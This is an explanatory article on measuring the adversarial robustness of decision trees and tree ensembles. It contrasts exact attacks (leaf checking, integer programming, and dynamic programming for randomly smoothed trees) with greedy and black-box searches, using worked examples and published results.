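# Exact and greedy attacks on decision trees, and how robustness estimates depend on which is used

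## What a robustness number for a decision tree measures

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by running it through a sequence of threshold tests on its features. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) mentions fraud detection and malware detection as uses of large models built from such trees. In these applications, somebody has a motive to alter the input, for instance by splitting a payment in two or padding a file with harmless code. A tree's adversarial robustness is the size of the smallest alteration that makes its prediction wrong, and researchers measure it by searching for that alteration. An exact attack is guaranteed to find it, while a greedy attack, which takes the best single step available each time, may miss it. The two attacks can therefore give different numbers for the same tree, and any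 error in the greedy number makes the tree look more robust than it is.

### Trees, leaves and boxes

Each internal node of a tree holds one feature and one threshold. An input whose value of that feature is at or below the threshold goes to the left child, and any other input goes to the right. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction.

Take an invented tree that a lender might use, with two features scaled to run from 0 to 1: income and length of credit history. The root splits on income at 0.5. Applicants at or below that need a credit history above 0.8 for approval, while applicants above it need only 0.3. That makes four leaves:

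| Leaf | Income | Credit history | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 0.5 | up to 0.8 | reject |
| B | up to 0.5 | above 0.8 | approve |
| C | above 0.5 | up to 0.3 | reject |
| D | above 0.5 | above 0.3 | approve |

Every row of the table describes a rectangle. In any number of dimensions, the path to a leaf fixes one interval per feature, because each test involves a single feature. The resulting region is the leaf box. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) construct the boxes from the top down. The root's box is the whole input space, and each child's box is its parent's box with one interval shortened by the split. The leaf boxes cover the input space without overlapping, and the prediction is constant inside each one.

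Practitioners often combine many trees into an ensemble. In a boosted ensemble, each leaf holds a number instead of a label, and the model adds up the numbers its trees output. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) writes this sum as F(x) = f₁(x) + … + f_T(x), and the sign of F decides between two classes. A random forest averages its trees, but dividing a sum by the number of trees does not change its sign, so the same formula covers it. With more than two classes, each class has its own group of trees and the largest total wins. These ensembles can be large. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) attacks one handwritten-digit classifier that has 200 trees for each of ten classes.

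An ensemble's output is still constant on boxes, because each input falls in one leaf of every tree and the overlap of those leaf boxes is also a box. But K trees with N leaves each allow up to N^K combinations of leaves, though many have no overlap, so exact attacks on ensembles can require a lot of computation.

### Measuring the size of a change

An adversary with no limits could replace the input with an entirely different one, so a robustness claim must limit how much the adversary can change the input. The literature uses four distances to measure this change. The ℓ0 distance is the number of features changed, ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is their Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change.

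Suppose an applicant has income 0.4 and credit history 0.2. The tree puts this applicant in leaf A and rejects. Two leaves would approve, and the cost of reaching a leaf is easy to work out: a feature already inside the leaf's interval costs nothing, and any other feature has to move to the nearest edge. (Strictly it has to move a hair past the edge when the edge is a lower one, which the figures here ignore.)

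| Route to approval | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf B: credit history up by 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leaf D: both features up by 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

Leaf B is nearest under ℓ0 and leaf D is nearest under the other three distances, so a radius means little unless we state which distance it uses.

The appropriate distance depends on the data. Most work on trees with numerical features uses ℓ∞, partly because the set of permitted inputs is then a box, like the region belonging to each leaf. Every feature may move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others, so the adversary can reach a given leaf if the two boxes' intervals overlap for every feature. Chen and colleagues, in the verification paper, also rescale every feature to the range 0 to 1 so that radii are comparable across datasets.

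ℓ∞ distance is useless for yes/no features, since any change has size one. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes molecules by 1,024 binary features recording which chemical substructures are present. The natural budget there is a count, and the radius r is the number of entries the adversary may flip.

### Two numbers from one set of distances

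The basic quantity is the minimal adversarial distance, the smallest change to one input that flips the prediction:

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the model, x is the input, δ is the vector of changes, and ‖δ‖ is its size under the distance the researcher chose. For the loan applicant, r* is 0.1 under ℓ∞ and 1 under ℓ0.

Papers mostly summarize these per-input distances in one of two ways. One is the average of r* over a set of test inputs. The other is robust accuracy at a fixed radius, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For a single tree, *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) counts an input toward this share if the tree classifies it correctly and the adversary cannot move it to a leaf with a different label.

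Robust accuracy can be far below ordinary accuracy. In their paper on robust training, Chen and colleagues compare two ways of splitting ten points in two dimensions. A horizontal split classifies 80% of the points correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an adversary can push any of them into the wrong class, so worst-case accuracy is zero. A vertical split classifies only 70% correctly, but its accuracy stays at 70% after the worst permitted changes.

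Both summary figures come from the same list of distances. If a misclassified input is assigned distance zero, robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε. Andriushchenko and Hein write the complement, robust test error, as the share whose minimal change has size ε or less. Zhang and colleagues instead measure r* from the model's own prediction, right or wrong, so a misclassified input can have a large r* that is not a sign of a good model.

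Suppose two made-up models are each tested on five inputs. Model 1 has distances 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.35, and Model 2 has 0, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.13. Both average 0.1, but four of Model 1's distances are below 0.1, compared with only one of Model 2's.

| | Average distance | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 | at ε = 0.1 | at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

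The models have the same average, but Model 2 looks much better at a radius of 0.1 and worse at 0.2. Both figures are correct. A single very robust input can keep an average high, and robust accuracy depends heavily on the radius the researcher chooses.

Binary search can also recover the distance r* from a procedure that determines whether any change within ε flips the prediction. It tries a radius, then a smaller one if a flip exists or a larger one if none does. Chen and colleagues do this in ten steps per input. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that the yes/no question can take less computation than finding the distance, because it only requires settling whether a bad case exists within the radius, not finding the worst case.

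### Certificate, truth and attack

For a large ensemble, r* is often unknown, so researchers report an upper or lower bound on it instead.

Any successful attack gives a number at or above r*. If somebody has found a change of size 0.6 that flips the prediction, the smallest such change cannot be larger than 0.6, though it may well be smaller. A certificate works from below: it is a proof that no change within some radius flips the prediction, so r* cannot lie under that radius. For every input, then:

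certified radius ≤ r* ≤ radius suggested by an attack

The loan applicant shows how the right-hand side can be wrong. Consider a greedy attack that changes one feature at a time and stops once the prediction flips. Raising income alone leads to leaf C, which also rejects. Raising credit history alone by 0.6 leads to leaf B and flips the prediction, so the attack reports 0.6, although the true ℓ∞ distance is 0.1. The attack misses leaf D because reaching it requires changing two features together, and neither of those changes flips the prediction alone.

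Chen and colleagues measured all three quantities on boosted ensembles. Their certificate comes from a method that bounds the ensemble's output, and the exact value comes from mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a general exact optimisation method. The attack is a black-box procedure, one that sees only the model's predicted labels. It isn't greedy in the sense used here, but it has the same lack of guarantee. These are average ℓ∞ distances over 500 inputs per dataset:

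| Dataset | Certificate | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

On breast-cancer, the three figures are nearly equal. The attack overstates the true distance by about 30% on diabetes and by a factor of roughly 35 on webspam. A reader who had only the attack's figure couldn't tell how far it was above the true distance.

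The ordering holds for each input, but it is guaranteed for averages only if they cover the same inputs. Exact attacks are slow, so they are sometimes averaged over fewer inputs. For an ensemble trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues list a certificate of 0.011, an exact value of 0.014 and an attack at 0.029, but the exact value averages 50 inputs and the attack 500. The numbers still fall in the expected order, but the ratio between the exact value and the attack is only approximate because the samples differ.

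Robust accuracy is bounded in the same way, because a certificate can only undercount the robust inputs and an attack can only overcount them. Suppose a single input had the three diabetes distances. At a radius of 0.055, the attack would find nothing and count the input as robust, although a change of 0.049 flips its prediction. At a radius of 0.045, the certificate would not cover the input, although no change that small flips its prediction. Chen and colleagues report 78% verified accuracy at ε = 0.2 for a robustly trained MNIST ensemble, so its robust accuracy at that radius is at least 78%.

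Certificates can be very pessimistic too. Lee and colleagues certified a neural network for black-and-white digits whose output averages over random changes to the input, then checked the certificate by trying every change of one or two pixels. With one pixel, the certified accuracy was 0.921 and the exact accuracy was 0.954. With two pixels, they were 0.774 and 0.926, so about 15% of the test images were safe but not certified.

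A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, however crude the search, because it produces an altered input that anyone with access to the model can run to see the prediction change. A failed attack shows only that one procedure, with one starting point and one running time, found no such input. Andriushchenko and Hein note that many sophisticated defences for neural networks survived the attacks of their day and then fell to better ones. Certificates can prove that an input is robust, but not that it is vulnerable. When a certificate fails to cover an input, the input may be vulnerable or the proof technique may be too weak. Only an exact attack is conclusive in both directions, since it returns the nearest successful change and guarantees that nothing nearer exists.

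### Why gradient attacks do not carry over

Most standard attacks on neural networks use gradients. A network's output usually changes a little when the input changes a little, so an attacker can compute which direction hurts the correct prediction most, step that way and repeat. This doesn't work on a decision tree, because the output is constant inside each leaf box, where the gradient is zero, and jumps at the edges, where the gradient does not exist. For example, raising the loan applicant's income from 0.40 to 0.45 doesn't change the output, so the attacker gets no sign that approval is close. Adding trees makes the boxes smaller, but the output is still constant inside each one.

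A tree's lack of a gradient hinders gradient-based attacks, but it has no effect on how close an input is to the nearest wrong leaf. Chen and colleagues mention the belief that trees might be more robust than neural networks because they are non-smooth, but their experiments show that small changes fool ordinary tree ensembles too.

Attackers of trees have to search in some other way. Black-box attacks don't use the tree's structure. They use the distance to the decision boundary along a chosen direction. This distance often varies smoothly even when the tree's output does not. Other attacks use the tree's splits and leaves directly. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits Kantchelian and colleagues with an exact attack of this kind for tree ensembles, which finds the nearest adversarial input under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Greedy attacks also use the splits and leaves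 but follow only the most promising step.

An estimate from a greedy attack is an upper limit on the model's robustness, not a certificate at any radius. Published comparisons do not always distinguish between upper limits and certificates. In their experiment on molecules, Lee and colleagues used an exact attack on a randomly smoothed tree and a greedy search on an ordinary one, then plotted both results under the caption "guaranteed AUC" (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones). The word "guaranteed" is justified for the ordinary tree only if there is separate proof that the greedy search reached the worst case.

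## An ordinary tree: checking every leaf against greedy search

The loan applicant's distances came from listing the leaves that give approval, calculating the distance to each one by hand, and taking the smallest. The same calculation is an exact attack on any single tree. Chen and colleagues' verification paper shows that a computer can do it in time proportional to the size of the tree. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier case from 2018, when Bastani and colleagues verified a single tree to evaluate a reinforcement-learning policy (a learned rule for choosing actions). Even so, researchers have also used greedy searches to measure the robustness of single trees, and a published experiment shows how far off the results can be.

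### The exact attack, step by step

The attack starts from a tree, an input x with features x₁ to x_d, and a choice of distance.

1. Run x through the tree and note the predicted label.
2. For each leaf with a different label, read the leaf box off the path. The box gives every feature t an interval that runs from l_t (not included) to u_t (included). Either end can be infinite.
3. For each feature, compute the gap g_t between x_t and the interval:
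   - g_t = 0 if x_t is inside the interval
   - g_t = x_t − u_t if x_t is above it
   - g_t = l_t − x_t if x_t is below it
4. Combine the gaps into the distance from x to the box.
5. Take the smallest distance over all these leaves. This is r*.

Step 4 depends on the distance:

| Distance | From x to the leaf box |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features outside their intervals |
| ℓ1 | g₁ + … + g_d |
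| ℓ2 | √(g₁² + … + g_d²) |
| ℓ∞ | the largest g_t |

The result is exact because a changed input can flip the prediction only by landing in a leaf with a different label, and the attack computes the smallest change needed to reach each such leaf. Features can move independently inside a box, so the smallest change that reaches the box moves each feature by exactly its gap. Any other point in the box needs at least as large a change in every feature, so the same landing point is best under all four distances, and the choice of distance affects only which leaf is nearest. Wang and colleagues use this fact to extend the method from ℓ∞, the only distance in Chen and colleagues' paper, to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and every other ℓp distance.

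The tiny extra step past a lower edge matters for ℓ0 because an input exactly at l_t has a gap of zero but is outside the interval. The ℓ0 row therefore counts features outside their intervals instead of gaps above zero. Under the other distances, an attacker may be able to get arbitrarily close to r* without reaching it.

An attack that only tests whether an input is robust at a fixed radius can stop at the first leaf with a different label inside that radius. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, evaluate trees this way, checking whether any leaf of another class lies within ℓ∞ distance 0.1. Their training method also lets users define more specific adversaries by setting separate limits on how far each feature can increase or decrease. Users can also specify that only malicious inputs move, which suits spam filtering because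 normal senders have no reason to look like spammers. Leaf checking needs little change to handle these adversaries, because the permitted inputs still form a box and the overlap test for ℓ∞ still works.

Checking every leaf takes more work when the features constrain each other. For example, if two features must add up to a fixed total, the nearest point in a leaf's box may not be a valid input, so the attack has to solve a small optimisation problem for each leaf.

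### Repeated features and running time

Trees often test the same feature several times on one path. Suppose a path requires x₁ ≤ 0.5, then x₁ ≤ 0.3, then x₁ > 0.1, and the input has x₁ = 0.8. Adding up the change each test needs separately gives an ℓ1 distance of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, but lowering x₁ by 0.5, to 0.3, satisfies all three tests.

Leaf checking avoids counting the same change twice because it combines the tests on each feature before measuring distance. Each left turn lowers the feature's upper limit to the threshold, unless the limit is already lower, and each right turn raises the lower limit in the same way. The three tests above leave the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, and the attack counts the distance from the input to that interval once. Two tests on the same feature also can't require changes in opposite directions, since the input is above the interval, below it or inside it.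 If the tests contradict each other, the interval is empty and no input can reach the leaf, so the attack skips it.

A path with five tests limits at most five features, and every other feature has a gap of zero. The number of gap calculations for each leaf is therefore at most the depth of the tree, and the total for the attack is at most the number of leaves times the depth. Chen and colleagues give the running time as O(nd), for n nodes and d features, because they store an interval for every feature, even those the path doesn't test.

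They also describe a faster version for ℓ∞ that takes O(n) time. It walks through the tree once, carrying the largest gap so far. When the walk follows the branch that x would take, the figure stays the same. When it takes the other branch, the figure rises to the distance between x and the threshold, unless it is already larger. At each leaf with a different label, the algorithm compares the figure with the best one found so far. (The pseudocode in their appendix starts this running minimum at 0, which would make every answer 0. It has to start at infinity.)

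### Changing one feature at a time

This example uses a tree with three features, x1, x2 and x3, each equal to 0 or 1. The root splits on x1, its left child on x2 and its right child on x3, and a value of 0 always goes left. Each leaf holds the probability of class 1, and the tree predicts class 1 if that probability is above 0.5. For the input (0,0,0), the tree gives a probability of 0.9, which the adversary wants to lower.

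| Leaf, from left to right | Values needed | Probability of class 1 | Changes from (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 0.9 | none |
| Second | x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 0.6 | x2 |
| Third | x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | 1 | x1 |
| Fourth | x1 = 1, x3 = 1 | 0 | x1 and x3 |

In this table, only the fourth leaf predicts class 0, and reaching it takes two changes, so the exact attack returns r* = 2 under ℓ0.

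A greedy attack tries changing each feature, keeps the change that lowers the probability most, and stops when no change lowers it. From (0,0,0), changing x1 raises the probability to 1 and changing x2 lowers it to 0.6. Changing x3 does nothing, because the tree tests x3 only on inputs that go right at the root, and this one goes left. So the attack changes x2. From (0,1,0), changing x1 raises the probability to 1, changing x3 still does nothing, and changing x2 back returns the probability to 0.9. The attack therefore stops at 0.6 with the prediction unchanged.

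| Radius r | Lowest probability, exact | Lowest probability, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two attacks agree at radius 1, as they would on any tree with yes/no features, because trying every one-feature change is a complete search at that radius. From radius 2 onwards, the exact attack drives the probability to zero, while the greedy attack makes the input look safe even if the adversary can change every feature. The greedy attack never reaches the fourth leaf because it would have to start by changing either x1, which raises the probability, or x3, which has no effect, and it accepts neither change.

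The greedy attack's result here depends on its stopping rule. Suppose it had to spend its whole budget, changing one new feature at a time, even when no change helped. After x2 it would change x3, which leaves the probability the same, and then x1, which brings it to (1,1,1) and a probability of 0. It would then report a distance of 3 instead of finding no flip, but the true distance is still 2.

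Trying pairs of features would solve this tree, but a deeper one could have a leaf that can be reached only by changing three or four features together. In their work on ensembles, Zhang and colleagues explain that one-feature moves get stuck because several features jointly bound each leaf, so changing one at a time is unlikely to reach some leaves.

### Searching from leaf to nearby leaf

A greedy attack can avoid this trap by choosing a target leaf instead of a single feature. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) proposed such a search in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, to their knowledge the first attack designed for decision trees. The search starts at the leaf the input reaches, goes up to the parent, and looks in the parent's other branch for a leaf with a different label. If there isn't one, it goes up another level and repeats the search. When it finds one, it changes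 the input to meet the tests on the path to that leaf.

On the tree above, this search finds the correct answer. The first leaf's sibling has probability 0.6, which is still class 1, so the search moves up to the root and searches the right subtree. There it finds the leaf with probability 0 and changes x1 and x3 together. If the tree has a reachable leaf with another label, the search always finds one, at the latest when it reaches the root.

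The loan tree shows where greedy search goes wrong. The applicant is in leaf A. Its sibling, leaf B, predicts approval, so the search stops there and reports a change of 0.6. Leaf D also predicts approval and is at an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.1, but it is on the other side of the root, so the search never reaches it. Under ℓ0, the search happens to be right because leaf B is the nearest.

Leaves that are near each other in the tree, meaning that their paths separate late, can be far apart in feature space. How far an input must move to reach another leaf depends on its distance from the thresholds, and a test's position in the tree gives no information about that distance. Ordinary training chooses the root's split because it separates the whole training set well, so some inputs will lie very close to the root's threshold and far from the last threshold on their path. There is no general limit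 on the resulting error. With features scaled from 0 to 1, an input could have to move almost 1 to reach the sibling leaf but only 0.001 to reach a leaf across the root.

A quick check can sometimes confirm a greedy answer. A change that flips the prediction has to reverse at least one test on the input's path. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, r* therefore cannot be smaller than the distance from the input to the nearest threshold on that path. If the greedy search returns this distance, its answer is correct. For the loan applicant, the nearest threshold is 0.1 away, so this check cannot confirm an answer of 0.6.

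Papernot and colleagues wanted altered inputs that fool one model so that they could test whether the same inputs fool other models. They designed their search for that purpose, not to measure robustness, so any misclassified input would do. They state that the algorithm does not explicitly minimise the change but in practice alters only a tiny proportion of the features. On handwritten digits, its changes had an average ℓ1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on a neural network and two linear models.

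The search changes few features because it alters only those that appear on one path, and a path in a tree of depth five has at most five. It does not limit the size of each change, so it is better suited to ℓ0 than to ℓ∞.

Implementations can add further error. The notebook *ART decision tree classifier attack* demonstrates a version of this search from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. The code changes only the features that have the wrong value for the new leaf, and by default it moves each one 0.001 past its threshold. Users can increase this offset, although the notebook warns that a very large value might push features outside their normal range. A larger offset also makes the reported distance longer without making the tree more robust, so the offset should be as small as possible when estimating r*.

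### How large the gap is in practice

Chen and colleagues, in their paper on robust training, ran this greedy search and an exact attack on the same single trees. On each of three small datasets, with 8 to 34 features, they trained one tree in the ordinary way and another with their own method, which scores each possible split after an adversary has moved the training points near it. The trees were four or five levels deep. They tested the attacks on 100 inputs per dataset, or the whole test set if it was smaller, and used only inputs that the tree classified correctly. Each attack ran until it had succeeded on all of them, so a weak attack produces a longer average distance, not a lower success rate.

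The third attack in the comparison is the black-box method of Cheng and colleagues, which also produced the attack distances for the boosted ensembles. It picks a direction and uses binary search to find how far the input must move that way before the label changes. It then makes small random adjustments to the direction to estimate which way the distance decreases, and repeats.

These are the average ℓ∞ distances:

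| Dataset | Training | Greedy search | Black-box attack | Exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | ordinary | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.173 |
| breast-cancer | robust | 0.501 | 0.531 | 0.463 |
| diabetes | ordinary | 0.206 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| diabetes | robust | 0.397 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
| ionosphere | ordinary | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| ionosphere | robust | 0.408 | 0.388 | 0.358 |

On the ordinary trees, greedy search overstates the average distance by a factor of 2.1 for breast-cancer and 3.4 for diabetes, but by only 18% for ionosphere. The diabetes tree is less robust than the ionosphere tree, with exact average distances of 0.060 and 0.096, but greedy search reverses this ranking by giving 0.206 and 0.113.

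An error of this size could also change a claim about robust accuracy. The exact distances for the ordinary diabetes tree average 0.060. Since distances cannot be negative, at most about 60% of them can be 0.1 or more, so at least about 40% of the attacked inputs are not robust at ε = 0.1. The greedy average of 0.206 is consistent with all of them being robust at that radius.

The greedy error is smaller on the robustly trained trees, at 8% for breast-cancer, 96% for diabetes and 14% for ionosphere. This is possibly because robust training tends to place thresholds where there are few training points. Fewer inputs would then be close to a threshold high in the tree, and greedy search does worst on those inputs. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

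Their appendix gives exact ℓ1 distances for the same trees, which help show where the greedy search went wrong. ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, while ℓ∞ takes only the largest, so the two minimal distances for an input are equal only if changing one feature is enough to reach the nearest flip.

| Dataset | Training | Exact ℓ∞ | Exact ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | ordinary | 0.173 | 0.270 |
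| breast-cancer | robust | 0.463 | 0.534 |
| diabetes | ordinary | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| diabetes | robust | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| ionosphere | ordinary | 0.096 | 0.127 |
| ionosphere | robust | 0.358 | 0.358 |

For the robustly trained diabetes and ionosphere trees, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ averages are practically identical, so changing one feature must have been enough, or very nearly enough, to achieve the smallest flip on almost every input. An attack that tried every possible change to a single feature would have come very close to the exact answer. Yet greedy search reported 0.397 on the diabetes tree, about twice the true distance, because it chose the wrong leaf, not because it missed a combination of features. On the ordinary trees, the ℓ1 averages are clearly higher, so for at least some inputs the nearest flip under ℓ∞ requires changing several features together, and an attack limited to one feature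 would overstate the distance.

The black-box attack comes within 15% of the exact distance on all six trees and beats the greedy search on five. Chen and colleagues conclude that a straightforward greedy search is not as good as a sophisticated general attack, even though only the greedy search uses the tree's structure. This makes sense because the black-box attack keeps trying to shorten the distance after it finds a point that flips the prediction, while the greedy search stops at the first suitable leaf.

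### What the exact answer costs

Chen and colleagues present the black-box attack's accuracy as an advantage because the attack avoids "expensive MILPs", the integer programs that supplied their exact distances. Avoiding them matters for large ensembles, but a single tree does not need integer programming. Leaf checking, which several of the same researchers published later that year, gives the same minimal distances. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves and at most five tests on each path, so an exact attack takes at most 160 gap calculations per input, each a small subtraction and comparison. For 100 inputs, that is at most 16,000 calculations.

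Even the integer programs were quick on small models. In the verification paper, Chen and colleagues timed both attacks on a four-tree ensemble for breast-cancer data. The exact attack averaged 0.012 seconds per input and the black-box attack 2.18 seconds.

Leaf checking is still practical for much larger trees. Ordinary training puts at least one training example in every leaf, so a tree trained on 60,000 images has at most 60,000 leaves. If the tree were 30 levels deep, leaf checking would take at most 1.8 million gap calculations per input, which a modern computer can do in well under a second. Greedy search avoids only some of these calculations, and it may have to look through most of the tree when no nearby leaf has a different label.

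*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) chooses its attack on these grounds. It compares an exact attack, the search by Papernot and colleagues and the black-box attack on nine two-class datasets. It uses the exact attack for single decision trees and an approximate version for random forests, where the exact one takes too much computation. For a single ordinary tree, computing time is not a good reason to report a greedy estimate, because the exact distance takes almost no extra time to compute.

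## A randomly smoothed tree: the exact attack by dynamic programming

Leaf checking is exact on an ordinary tree because each input lands in one leaf, which alone determines the prediction. A randomly smoothed tree averages the tree's outputs over randomly changed copies of the input, so every leaf can affect the result. Lee and colleagues found an exact attack for smoothed trees with yes/no features. It uses dynamic programming, solving a small problem for each subtree once, storing the answers in a table and combining them to solve larger problems.

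### Averaging over random flips

Each feature of the input x is 0 or 1. The smoothing noise independently keeps each feature's value with probability α or flips it with probability β = 1 − α. The smoothed output is the tree's average output over all noisy copies of x, weighted by each copy's probability.

Smoothing limits how much an adversary can gain from changing any one feature, because the adversary must choose the changes before the noise is added, and the noise may undo them. Suppose α is 0.8 and the adversary changes a feature from 0 to 1. The chance that the tree receives a 1 for this feature rises from 20% to 80%. For any tree, one change can therefore move the smoothed output by at most 0.6, whereas without smoothing it can take the output from 1 to 0.

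More noise gives more protection but makes the output less informative. At α = 1 there is no noise, so the smoothed tree is the ordinary tree. At α = 0.5 all noisy copies are equally likely whatever the input, so the model returns the same output for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. For their black-and-white digits, Lee and colleagues tried seven values of α between 0.72 and 0.96 and chose 0.8.

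The example below also uses 0.8, with the three-feature tree and the input (0,0,0) from the previous section. The root tests x1, its left child tests x2, and its right child tests x3. A value of 0 goes left. The table gives the chance that a noisy copy reaches each leaf, for this input and for the one an adversary creates by changing x1 and x3.

| Leaf | Probability of class 1 | Chance of reaching it from (0,0,0) | Chance of reaching it from (1,0,1) |
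|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Third | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| **Smoothed output** | | **0.832** | **0.328** |

The original input still has a 4% chance of ending up in the fourth leaf, and the altered one has only a 64% chance.

Leaf checking would find that the fourth leaf is two changes away and stop there. But changing x2 as well lowers the output further, from 0.328 to 0.292, even though x2 is not on the path to that leaf. x2 matters because the noise flips x1 back in 20% of the copies, which then go left at the root and reach the test on x2.

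A larger tree has too many combinations of changes for an attacker to try them all. A full tree of depth five has 31 tests. If each test uses a different feature, there are 206,367 ways to change between one and five features, and the attacker would have to recompute the smoothed output for each one.

### Computing the output without listing the copies

The clean output doesn't require going through the noisy copies either. At any node i, x has a value for the feature that the node tests, and this value points to one of the two children. Call that child s, for the same side as x, and the other child o. A noisy copy that arrives at node i goes to s if the noise keeps the feature, and to o if the noise flips it. The average output from node i downwards is therefore

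pred[i] = α · pred[s] + β · pred[o]

and for a leaf, pred is simply the leaf's value. The formula also applies at nodes that x itself would never visit, since noisy copies can get there.

In the example, the left child gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the right child gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The root then gives 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.832, which agrees with the table.

If an adversary changes a feature, α and β swap places at the node that tests it. The attack depends on every other node's formula staying the same, which holds as long as the tree tests each feature only once.

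### The worst output at each node

Let adv[i, r] be the lowest average output an adversary can cause from node i downwards by changing at most r features. The attack computes adv[root, r] by filling in the children's entries before their parent's. There are two cases at each node.

If the adversary leaves the node's own feature alone, all r changes are available for the two subtrees. Giving k of them to the subtree under s leaves r − k for the one under o:

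α · adv[s, k] + β · adv[o, r − k], for k = 0, 1, …, r

If the adversary changes the node's feature, that uses up one change and swaps the weights:

β · adv[s, k] + α · adv[o, r − 1 − k], for k = 0, 1, …, r − 1

The entry adv[i, r] is the smallest of these 2r + 1 values. It is exact because the two subtrees share no features, so a change on one side doesn't affect the other. For any fixed division of the budget, the worst overall result is therefore the weighted sum of the worst results on each side. Every set of r or fewer changes corresponds to one of the options in the two cases, so the minimum covers all possible attacks.

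With a budget of zero, only one option is left, so adv[i, 0] equals pred[i]. Lee and colleagues' published pseudocode fills in the entries from r = 1 upwards but also reads those for r = 0, which it never sets. An implementation has to set them to the leaf's value at a leaf and to the clean output at every other node. Leaving them at zero would make the tree look much more fragile than it is.

These are all the entries for the example:

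| Node | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left child (tests x2) | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Right child (tests x3) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Root (tests x1) | 0.832 | 0.688 | 0.328 | 0.292 |

Each child tests a single feature, so its entries stop falling after r = 1. The root's entry for r = 2 is the smallest of five values:

| x1 | Changes given to the left | Changes given to the right | Output |
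|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.688 |
| unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.568 |
| unchanged | 0 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.712 |
| changed | 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.772 |
| changed | 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.328 |

This gives the worst output but not the input that causes it. To recover that input, the program must store which option produced the minimum for each entry, then follow the stored options down from the root. For r = 2, the stored option changes x1 and leaves one change for the right child, where the stored option changes x3, so the worst input is (1,0,1). Evaluating pred on this input gives 0.328 again, which is a useful check on the code.

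All of this assumes that the model predicts class 1 and the attacker wants to lower its output. For an input in class 0, the attacker takes the largest value at each step instead of the smallest.

Computing the entries from r = 0 to r = R takes (R + 1)² combinations per test. For the tree with 31 tests and a budget of five changes, that is 31 × 36 = 1,116 combinations, each with two multiplications and an addition. They replace 206,367 recomputations of the whole output. The program can also skip some combinations, because a subtree with m tests can have at most m changes.

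### Greedy search on the smoothed tree

Greedy search starts by trying each single change. Changing x1 gives an output of 0.808, x2 gives 0.688 and x3 gives 0.712, so the search changes x2. From there, also changing x1 would raise the output to 0.772 and also changing x3 would lower it to 0.568, so the search changes x3. Only x1 is left, and changing it brings the output to 0.292.

| Radius r | Exact attack | Features changed | Greedy search | Features changed |
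|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | x2 | 0.688 | x2 |
| 2 | 0.328 | x1, x3 | 0.568 | x2, x3 |
| 3 | 0.292 | x1, x2, x3 | 0.292 | x1, x2, x3 |

At r = 2, greedy search lowers the output by 0.264, about half of the largest possible fall, 0.504. It misses the best pair of features because that pair does not contain the best single feature, which the search picks first and cannot drop. Greedy search matches the exact attack again at r = 3 only because both have then changed every feature.

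Unlike on the ordinary tree, the search doesn't get stuck here. Changing x3 lowers the output immediately because 20% of the noisy copies already go right at the root. The only problem is that the search makes the changes in a bad order.

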